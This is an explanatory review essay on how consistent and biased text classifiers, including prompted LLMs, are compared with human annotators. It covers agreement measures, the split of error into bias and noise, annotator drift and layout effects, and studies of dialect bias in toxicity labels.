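# Bias and consistency in AI text classifiers compared with human annotators

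## What it means for a text label to be consistent or biased

Text labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category or score to a piece of text. A label may mark a product review as negative, a comment as toxic, a speech as being about taxation, or an essay as worth four points out of six. Social scientists count labels to study newspapers and parliaments, online platforms use them to decide which posts to remove, and companies use them to track customer opinion. For a long time people labelled texts by reading them, usually with a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules for assigning labels. Programs called text classifiers now do much of this work. Their most familiar use is sentiment analysis, which labels texts as positive, negative or neutral.

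The argument for replacing human annotators with programs is partly about cost and partly about quality. A person who labels a thousand comments gets tired, and may dislike some of the people who wrote them. Fatigue and dislike don't affect a program, and it gives the same text the same label from one day to the next. In its strong form, the argument is that programs are both more consistent and less biased than the annotators they replace.

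Research in the psychology of judgement gives respectable support to the claim that algorithms can be more consistent than people. Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that an organisation troubled by erratic judgements can sometimes replace them with a rule or an algorithm. His example was the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborns, which removes almost all the variation between physicians. But a more consistent classifier is not necessarily less biased, and "consistent" has several meanings, so a classifier can be consistent in one sense without being consistent in the others.

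### How programs assign labels

The simplest classifier is a word list, also called a dictionary. Someone gives each word on the list a score, say +2 for "excellent" and −2 for "awful", and the program adds up the scores of the words it finds in a text. "The food was excellent but the service was awful" scores zero, which is neutral. Anyone can inspect every step. All the human judgement is in the list, which is written once and applied to every text. If "cheap" has a negative score, a review that praises a cheap flight will lose points for it every time.

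A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It turns each text into numbers (word counts in the simplest systems, the output of a neural network in newer ones) and adjusts its internal weights until its results match the human labels as closely as possible. For a new text, it computes a score, such as 0.83 for "toxic", and assigns the label if the score passes a cut-off. Nobody specifies which words should matter, so the weights reflect any patterns in the examples that predict the labels, including patterns the annotators never considered.

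A large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text, can label new texts from written instructions alone. The researcher writes these instructions as a prompt, which should contain some context, the question, and the form the answer must take, according to Törnberg (2024) in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, stress that labels are generated this way too. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, given the prompt and anything generated so far. Suppose it gives "positive" a probability of 55% and "neutral" 45%. If the software always takes the most likely token, the label is "positive", though a small change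 to the instructions could change it to "neutral". If the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same text is labeled "neutral" nearly half the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

These methods can also be combined. Törnberg suggests that a researcher with a very large collection can have an LLM label part of it and then train a smaller, faster classifier on those labels. Whether used alone or together, the methods all depend on human judgement, which comes from whoever wrote the word list, the annotators who labelled the examples, or whoever wrote the prompt and the many people whose writing trained the model.

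### Four kinds of consistency

Annotators are consistent with themselves if they give the same text the same label each time. This is what most people mean when they call a program consistent. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for coding text, Klaus Krippendorff, a leading methodologist of content analysis, calls it stability. A word list always gives the same text the same label, and so, for practical purposes, does a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. A prompted LLM may not, even at the lowest temperature. Barrie and colleagues point out that the hardware spreads the arithmetic over many processors, which can shift the probabilities slightly from run to run, and a slight shift is enough to change the label of a borderline text.

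Consistency between annotators is a harder test, in which different people independently apply the same codebook to the same texts. Krippendorff is strict about independence. Recruiting close acquaintances, or letting annotators discuss doubtful cases and settle them by consensus, raises agreement, but that agreement no longer shows that strangers with the same codebook would produce the same labels. The counterpart for programs is agreement between different programs, such as two word lists or two companies' LLMs given the same prompt. Someone who runs only one classifier can't see this kind of inconsistency, which may be large.

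Consistency also means giving the same label when the question is reworded. "Is this comment hostile?" and "Does the writer express hostility?" ask the same thing, so an annotator should answer them the same way. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) treats agreement across equivalent prompts as a measurement property separate from agreement between annotators. Barrie and colleagues measure it by running several paraphrases of a prompt over the same texts and treating each paraphrase as another annotator. Wording matters for people too, since they work from a codebook. A word list has no instructions to reword, and a trained classifier reflects the wording its annotators were given.

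Consistency over time concerns periods long enough for the annotator or program to have changed. People remember the texts they have already labelled and adjust, so their definitions tend to shift over a project, as Törnberg notes. An LLM that receives each text separately does not drift in that way, but companies have altered their hosted models without notice and they withdraw old versions, so the same prompt may run on a different model next year. A word list saved in 2005 stays the same as the language changes, so it still counts "sick" as a negative word even if teenagers now use it to mean something else.

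A program that always gives the same text the same label is consistent with itself, but it may not be consistent in the other three senses. None of the four senses concerns whether the labels are correct. For example, a program that labels every text "neutral" is perfectly consistent in all four.

### Measuring agreement and error

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that two annotators label the same. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it flawed in nearly every important respect. Their main complaint is that the low end of the scale has no clear meaning, because two people labelling at random will still agree on many texts. How many depends on the number of categories and how often they use each one, so 80% agreement may be well above chance or no better than chance.

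Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that the annotators agree perfectly, 0 means that the labels are unrelated to the texts, and a negative value means that the annotators disagree more than they would by chance.

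If two annotators read the same 100 texts and each marks 5 as positive, with no overlap, they agree on the 90 texts that neither marked. Their percentage agreement is 90%, and their observed disagreement is 0.10. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random from all 200, of which 10 are positive and 190 are not. That probability is 2 × (10 × 190) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.0955. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.0955, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance despite the 90% agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for two annotators and two categories that leads to the same number.

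The result depends on prevalence, the share of texts that carry a given label. If each annotator had marked 50 texts positive and they had still disagreed on 10, the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.80. If each had marked only 5 texts positive and they had agreed on 4 of them, agreement would be 98% and alpha 0.79. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, though James (2026) cautions in *Counting on Consensus* that no set of thresholds for such measures is universally accepted.

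Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with numerical scores, where a disagreement between 2 and 9 should count for more than one between 2 and 3. Alpha is undefined for two copies of the program that labels everything "neutral", because the chance disagreement is zero. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing criticism that alpha and other chance-corrected measures regularly produce paradoxes.

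Researchers use a different set of measures to score a classifier against reference labels, which are human labels that they treat as correct and often call the gold standard. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the classifier matches the reference. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are toxic and a classifier flags 12 comments, 6 of them correctly. It has missed 4 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a program that never flags anything.

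The F1 score distinguishes the classifier from a program that flags nothing. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic (6 of 12, or 0.50), with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags (6 of 10, or 0.60). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives the classifier about 0.55. The program that flags nothing gets zero.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 6 of 90, or 6.7%. It is particularly useful for finding bias because researchers can compute it separately for each group of commenters. If one group wrote 20 of the 90 harmless comments and received 5 of the 6 false flags, its rate would be 25%, against 1.4% for everyone else. The overall accuracy would still be 90%. In Törnberg's example, a tenth of the texts describe a minority and a biased model mislabels 30%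 of them, which adds only 3 percentage points to the overall error rate, an increase many researchers would accept.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Bias here means error that goes in the same direction for a kind of text, author or subject, whatever the cause. This is broader than the everyday sense of prejudice, so a word list can be biased without anyone bearing ill will. Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A noisy team's shots scatter, while a biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, so one could predict fairly well where its next shot will go.

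The two add up in a simple way. If error is the distance between a judgement and the correct value, and one squares the errors and averages them, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors around that average (their standard deviation).

Suppose a person and a machine score the sentiment of texts on a ten-point scale. The person's scores are unbiased but vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 2 points, so their mean squared error is 0² + 2² = 4. The machine always scores 1.5 points too low, so its mean squared error is 1.5² + 0² = 2.25. If each scores a text once, the machine's squared error is therefore much smaller on average.

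However, labels are often used to estimate an average, such as the mood of a newspaper's coverage over a month. If the person's errors are independent of each other, the scores that are too high offset those that are too low, and the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of texts. The machine's errors are all in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce them.

| Texts averaged | Person (no bias, spread 2) | Machine (bias 1.5, no spread) |
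|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.25 |

With two texts, the person's average is already typically closer to the true average than the machine's. With a hundred, the person's average is typically off by about 0.2 points, while the machine's is still off by 1.5.

The example makes the person look better than real annotators, who have biases of their own. Someone who detests a politician will tend to mark down every text that praises her, and reading more of those texts will not remove that bias. The example also makes the machine look a little worse than it should, since its errors need not be constant. A word list might score one review 2 points too high because of a sarcastic "brilliant" and another 2 points too low because of "cheap". Running the program again reproduces both errors exactly, so it has no noise if noise means inconsistency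 with itself. Yet across a large collection these errors may cancel much as a person's do, while the part of the error that many texts share does not cancel and biases the overall result.

The effect of a bias on a comparison depends on which texts share it. If a classifier scores every text 1.5 points too low, the difference it finds between two newspapers is still correct, because the bias is the same for both. If it scores only texts about one subject too low, and one newspaper covers that subject more, part of the bias remains in the comparison and looks like a real difference between the newspapers.

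### Three yardsticks for bias

Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Kahneman recommends that organisations carry out a noise audit, in which several people judge the same case and the organisation looks at how far their judgments differ. On a target with no bull's-eye, we can still see how scattered the shots are, but not whether they are off to one side. To detect bias, a researcher therefore needs a substitute for the correct answer, and there are three main candidates.

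Classifiers are usually compared with human labels, which may come from experts or from a majority vote among ordinary annotators. The comparison shows on which kinds of text a classifier differs from human readers. The agreement figures that vendors of essay-scoring software publish come from such comparisons, as do most figures for how well LLMs label text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, list three possible explanations for a mismatch, which the comparison cannot tell apart: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the codebook allow more than one defensible reading.

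A classifier's agreement with human labels can also be misleading. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement can be repeated, and that researchers should not treat it as evidence of validity, meaning that the measurement is correct. Annotators can agree because they all misunderstand the concept in the same way. If they share a prejudice, a classifier that copies it scores higher than one that avoids it. Measuring agreement therefore can't reveal the shared human bias that automation is supposed to remove.

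A substitution test doesn't need a correct answer. The tester changes only a name, a group word or the dialect of a text and sees whether the label changes. If "My neighbour Adam shouted at me" gets a milder label than "My neighbour Ahmed shouted at me", the name has affected the label, even if human readers respond the same way. The test also works on people, but an annotator who sees both versions will probably guess its purpose. The versions therefore have to go to different annotators, and to enough of them that differences between individuals don't hide the effect.

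The test covers only the cues that someone thought to change. It does not show which of the two labels is wrong, and the classifier passes if both are wrong by the same amount. The two texts may also differ in meaning. A joke about one's own group may become an insult when it names another group instead, and then the label should change. Dialect is harder to test, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its tone or emphasis.

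An outside criterion is evidence of the right label that does not come from readers, such as the writer's own report of what they felt while writing. It is the only one of the three that can show that all readers, human and machine, are wrong in the same direction. Krippendorff observes that trusted standards seldom exist, and that where one does, there is little reason to label the texts except as a check on a small sample.

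Even then, the criterion has to measure what the label is supposed to measure. If a miserable person writes a cheerful message, an annotator who marks it as cheerful is wrong about the author but not about the text. For some labels, it is hard to say what the criterion would be. An author can report having been sad, but whether a comment is toxic depends largely on how other people take it, so the evidence again comes from readers.

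## How human annotators disagree, drift and lean

Human annotators supply most of the evidence about which labels are right, so any claim that a classifier improves on them depends on how consistent and fair they are. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) measured annotators' consistency in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. In their data, 83 annotators labelled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, based on the poster's apparent attitude. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones.

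### Agreement on sentiment

On the English tweets, annotators repeated their own label 78% of the time, and two different annotators agreed 68% of the time. The researchers mostly report a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts a disagreement between "negative" and "positive" four times as heavily as one between "neutral" and either. The table gives alpha for four languages, and its last column shows the best agreement that a classifier trained on the human labels reached with them.

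| Language | Same annotator, twice | Two annotators | Classifier and human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Polish | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Slovenian | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Bulgarian | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Agreement between annotators was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, in every language. Mozetič and colleagues propose lower minimums for sentiment, 0.6 for an annotator's self-agreement and 0.4 for agreement between annotators. Some of the worst figures are due to individual annotators. One person labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, with a self-agreement of only 0.24, and the researchers concluded that labelling a quarter of a million tweets had been largely a waste of effort. By contrast, the two people who did over 90% of the German labelling were fairly consistent, with self-agreement of 0.59 and 0.76, but alpha between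 German annotators was only 0.34.

Mozetič and colleagues treat agreement between annotators as an approximate upper limit on classifier performance. Researchers usually train and score a classifier on labels from the same people. If a second person matches those labels only some of the time, a program that imitates people is unlikely to do better. The Polish results fit this well. The classifier improved until it had about 150,000 training tweets, came close to the level of agreement between annotators, and then stopped improving. The English classifier was still improving after it had used all the available tweets.

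A classifier can exceed this ceiling, though. In Bulgarian the classifier scored slightly higher, which the researchers attributed to human agreement being too low to reflect how hard the task was. Suppose annotators choose between two labels, and each independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two of them will agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. A classifier that always gave the right label would agree with each of them 80% of the time. So a classifier that beats the ceiling may have averaged out the annotators' noise, or it may have learned the habits of one person who labelled most of the texts. It's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

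Annotators who see the same tweet again too soon may remember their first label, which inflates their self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) therefore waited two weeks before asking crowdworkers to relabel the same texts. For each of four tasks, they chose 50 texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The 16 people who finished repeated their own label 74% of the time overall and 69% of the time for sentiment. Different people agreed with each other 67% of the time overall and 64% for sentiment. Because the texts were hard and the participants few, these rates don't carry over to ordinary reviews or tweets, but they were close to what Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had found for hate speech over a similar interval. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how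 often annotators agreed with themselves.

### Fatigue, order and screen layout

Some inconsistency follows a pattern over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of "rather than" and similar contrasts in research papers, two annotators marked which examples annoyed them and labelled 80 examples twice without being told of the repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67. The second annotator found 5.6% of examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase looks more like a change of standard between sittings than fatigue.

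Fatigue itself is harder to demonstrate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an annotator of photographs who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate, but the researchers had picked this person out of 2,571 as an extreme case. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators of tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, and gave longer and longer runs of the same label. This looks like boredom, but the extra speed may have come from practice, because they spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about.

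Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators labelling hate speech became slightly less likely to mark a text as hateful or offensive as they labelled more texts. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that one label or score affects the next, sometimes making it more similar and sometimes more different. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who expects half the texts to be positive feels that a negative one is due after a positive one. If all the annotators see the texts in the same order, the effect falls on the same texts, so adding annotators won't remove it.

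Screen layout can affect labels more than any of the factors above. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of one task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets, the same definitions and the same two questions (whether the tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language), and differed only in how the questions were arranged. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

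| Arrangement of the questions | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

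Annotators found a quarter more hate speech in the same tweets under the fourth arrangement than under the first. The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common choice because it takes the fewest clicks, produced the lowest rates for both labels. Survey researchers have long known that people settle for a good-enough answer when a better one takes more effort. Beck saw something similar in people checking labels presented as an AI's suggestions, who corrected fewer of them when a correction took extra work. Annotators who looked for hate speech first marked 54.4% of their tweets as offensive, against 59.0% among those who looked for offensive language first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

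A layout effect is a bias, so hiring more people to use the same layout doesn't remove it. Taking the majority of the three labels didn't make the versions interchangeable either. For hate speech, alpha between the majority labels from any two versions was between 0.48 and 0.60, though part of that disagreement comes from the versions having different annotators.

### What annotators believe

Annotators also differ in what they think is acceptable to say. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five contained swearing aimed at no group, and five were in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including those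 on a standard scale of racist beliefs.

Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on the scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts. The correlation was −0.57, so belief scores accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservatives also found the posts less racist than liberals did (−0.44), while people who thought that hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53).

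The paper's abstract also reports a finding about AAVE, but it is much weaker than this one. People with higher racist-belief scores rated the AAVE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts, although the researchers had expected them to. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post, showed clearer signs of bias. Conservatives rated AAVE posts as both more offensive and more racist. This may help explain why toxicity classifiers wrongly flag AAVE, a problem that Sap and others had shown in 2019.

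Recruitment determines whether such leanings act as noise or as bias. They partly offset each other in a politically mixed panel but all push the labels in the same direction when the annotators are like-minded. Sap and colleagues note that the makers of some hate speech datasets deliberately chose liberal annotators. Such a panel will probably agree more than a mixed one, so its labels will look more reliable.

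### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers who train classifiers have usually treated disagreement as error. Mozetič and colleagues recommend dropping annotators who often contradict themselves and having a "master" annotator settle extreme disagreements. Others take a majority vote, or give more weight to annotators they estimate to be more reliable. Voting works well if there is a right answer and the annotators' errors are independent. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

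Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that there is one right answer. They claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, and they want crowd labels to record the range of reasonable interpretations. One can accept much of their practical advice without accepting that claim. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, acknowledges that annotators make mistakes, for instance through inattention, and uses the term "human label variation" only for cases where more than one label is plausible. In one of her examples, someone asked whether everything is OK answers that they are just mad at their agent. An annotator could reasonably read that as a yes or a no.

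Where readers really do differ, majority voting makes labels more consistent but hides the minority view. Suppose 40% of readers find a joke offensive. A majority of three readers picked at random will call it offensive about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 readers only about 2% of the time. The larger panel will almost always label the joke inoffensive, and that label doesn't show that two in five readers took offence.

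Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied disagreement in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), they found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone could not explain it. Plank reports that they found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. On the same task, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to choose the same label, which suggests that many of those who disagreed had read the sentences differently.

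When annotators in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues relabelled texts for sentiment after a fortnight, they matched their own earlier labels 69% of the time, only slightly more often than they matched other people's (64%). Annotators with settled views would have repeated nearly all their labels, so lasting differences of outlook can explain little of the disagreement on those texts. An honest reader can go either way on a finely balanced text, so the changes need not be mistakes. On the German tweets, by contrast, annotators repeated their own labels 81% of the time but matched each other only 50% of the time.

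Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to tell texts that divide people with firm views from texts that are merely unclear, but they couldn't. Two trained researchers who sorted the texts by hand often disagreed about which were which, and even after they settled their differences, the sorting was not clearly related to the agreement rates.

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues acted as three separate annotators and applied the codebooks for 14 political science studies. Their alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For one task with an alpha of 0.27, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64 when they relabelled the same texts. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the codebook rather than from carelessness or differing world views.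 But a codebook can also raise agreement merely by ruling out a defensible reading.

The field has been moving towards Plank's position. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from removing disagreement to modelling it, particularly for subjective labels such as toxicity. But Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, still see a "consensus trap" in the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise. Beck's distinction between objective and subjective tasks seems the most useful way to resolve this. The question of whether a speech mentions income tax nearly always has a right answer, and annotators who miss it have made an error. But whether a joke is offensive depends on who hears it, so a single label loses information even if every annotator was careful.

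### Which humans?

"Less biased than humans" has no clear meaning until someone says which humans. A classifier that marked 30% of the tweets used by Kern and colleagues as hate speech would mark too many compared with annotators who answered both questions on one screen, but too few compared with annotators who went through all their tweets for hate speech first.

The choice of annotators matters in the same way. Sap and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxicity. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. Both correlations are weak and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence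 that the system leaned towards the first group. Still, a company that tested Perspective against the first group's ratings would have reported a higher correlation.

The comparison also depends on how skilled the annotators are and how many label each text. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the three researchers less than recent LLMs did, so a program may well outperform hurried crowdworkers without outperforming careful specialists. It may also be closer to the right score than any one annotator but further from it than the average of ten. Many projects never collect ten labels per text. Mozetič and colleagues had only one annotator each for Russian, Swedish, Hungarian, Slovak and Portuguese, so the "human" label for a tweet in those languages was one person's opinion.

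## What training does with noisy and biased labels

A trained classifier can be more accurate than its annotators because random errors are very hard to learn, but it learns systematic errors as easily as correct labels.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated the patients from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could compare the ratings with the diagnoses.

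For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores that came as close as possible to that person's ratings. He used the diagnoses only to test these formulas. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 79% of the time.

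The formulas won because they were consistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate a profile differently from how they would have rated it the day before. Tiredness has nothing to do with the 11 scores, so the fitted weights largely average it out. But a formula also loses something, since a psychologist may notice a telling combination of scores that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg wrote the balance as

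formula's advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's formula and the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ is the correlation between the best possible weighted sum and the diagnoses. G measures how closely the formula matches that sum, and C measures how much valid information the psychologist has that neither the formula nor the sum captures. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The first term, the gain from consistency, is about 0.072, and the second, the loss of insight, is about 0.045. The difference of about 0.027 is close to the advantage of 0.03 that Goldberg observed.

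The advantage is small and could be reversed for text, because a weighted sum of word counts would miss irony, which most readers catch. Averaging also worked better than modelling. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that mean correlated at only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

A formula also keeps whatever is wrong with the judge's weights, so modelling a judge removes the noise in the error equation but not the bias. The correlation with the diagnoses was 0.14 for the least accurate psychologist and 0.16 for the least accurate formula. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

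### Random errors and errors that depend on the text

The same thing happens with labels that take only two values. Suppose that a share p of the posts with certain features are really toxic, and that annotators give the wrong label at random at a rate r, whatever the post. The share that end up with a toxic label consists of the toxic posts they got right, p(1 − r), plus the harmless posts they got wrong, (1 − p)r. This simplifies to

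labelled share = (1 − 2r)p + r

If the true share p is 0.5, the labelled share is also 0.5. As long as the error rate r is below 0.5, labelling errors never move a share from one side of 0.5 to the other. With an error rate of 20%, a true share of 90% becomes 74%, and a true share of 30% becomes 38%. A classifier that learns these shares and flags whatever exceeds 0.5 will make the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels, even though a fifth of its training labels are wrong.

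This protection applies only to a cut-off of 0.5. No labelled share can exceed 80% here, so a platform that removed only posts scoring above 0.9 would remove nothing. Random errors also bring the labelled shares closer together, so telling two kinds of post apart at this error rate takes roughly three times as many examples, or more.

The protection fails when the error rate depends on the kind of text. Suppose annotators always recognise toxic posts, but wrongly mark harmless posts as toxic 30% of the time in one dialect and 5% of the time in all others. If a share p of posts is really toxic, the share labelled toxic is 0.30 + 0.70p in the first dialect and 0.05 + 0.95p in the others. For a kind of post that is really toxic 35% of the time in every dialect, these shares are about 55% and 38%. A classifier that can pick up the dialect from spelling and vocabulary will therefore flag such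 posts only in the first dialect. More training data won't help, because it only makes the classifier's estimate of the 55% more precise.

### What majority votes and cut-offs do to bias

A majority vote reduces errors more for some kinds of text than for others. If each annotator mislabels a harmless post with probability q, independently of the others, a majority of three gets it wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. The table also gives the figures for five annotators.

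| One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

When three annotators vote on each post, both error rates in the example fall, but the rate for the first dialect falls by a much smaller proportion. Harmless posts in that dialect go from 6 times as likely as others to get a toxic label to about 30 times as likely. The gap between the rates narrows slightly, from 25 to 21 percentage points, so whether voting reduces the bias depends on how one measures it. If the two groups write equally many harmless posts, the first group's share of the wrong labels rises from 86% to 97%.

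When each annotator is wrong 60% of the time, voting makes the labels less accurate, because the majority is usually wrong. This can happen when most annotators don't know the dialect. Xu and Jurgens note a similar problem on complex tasks, where experts may be outnumbered.

The classifier's cut-off can then amplify the annotators' bias or remove it from the classifier's decisions. Suppose that 60% of the harmless posts with some feature have a toxic label in the training data, and that nothing in the text indicates which ones. The classifier will give every such post a score of about 0.6 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, flag all of them. If the share were 30%, it would flag none.

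An average of 30% may include both cases. Suppose a third of the dialect's harmless posts contain a particular word, and annotators mark these as toxic 70% of the time but mark the others only 10% of the time. The average is 30%. A classifier trained on these labels will flag every post that contains the word and none of the others, so it flags 33% of the posts. The overall rate has hardly changed, but annotators passed 30% of the harmless posts containing the word, and the classifier passes none. It is more consistent than the annotators and also more biased against people who use the word.

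### Dialect and toxicity labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of bias in two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned from tweet locations and census data which words are typical of AAVE and which of white Americans' English. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAVE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first set (about 25,000 tweets) and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second (about 100,000).

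They then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAVE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for the second classifier, which used the label "abusive", were 26.0% and 4.5%. The reference labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels, so the classifiers had added errors of their own to any bias in the labels. This is what one would expect if applying a cut-off had turned a tendency in the labels into a firmer rule.

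Someone looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on AAVE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had marked 77% of the tweets in that dataset as offensive, and probably a higher share of the AAVE tweets, so a classifier could label most AAVE tweets correctly by flagging nearly all of them.

The same pattern appeared in other tweets. In a collection with estimated dialects, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAVE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. In another collection, where users had reported their own race in a survey, the average was 20.0% for tweets by Black users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. Sap and colleagues interpreted these gaps as bias because they assumed, without testing it, that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

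A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that the labels are wrong. The makers of the first dataset began their search for tweets with a list of hate speech terms, so their sample of AAVE may be unrepresentative. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier could learn and amplify that correlation even from perfect labels, and proposes training classifiers to ignore signs of dialect.

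Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators were partly responsible by having three groups of crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets, the second also saw the estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group judged each tweet, and their answers were scored 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". For AAVE tweets, the average score on whether a tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the other two. The average on whether the tweet offended the annotator personally was 0.33 in the first group and 0.25 in the group asked to consider race, while seeing the dialect alone made no significant difference.

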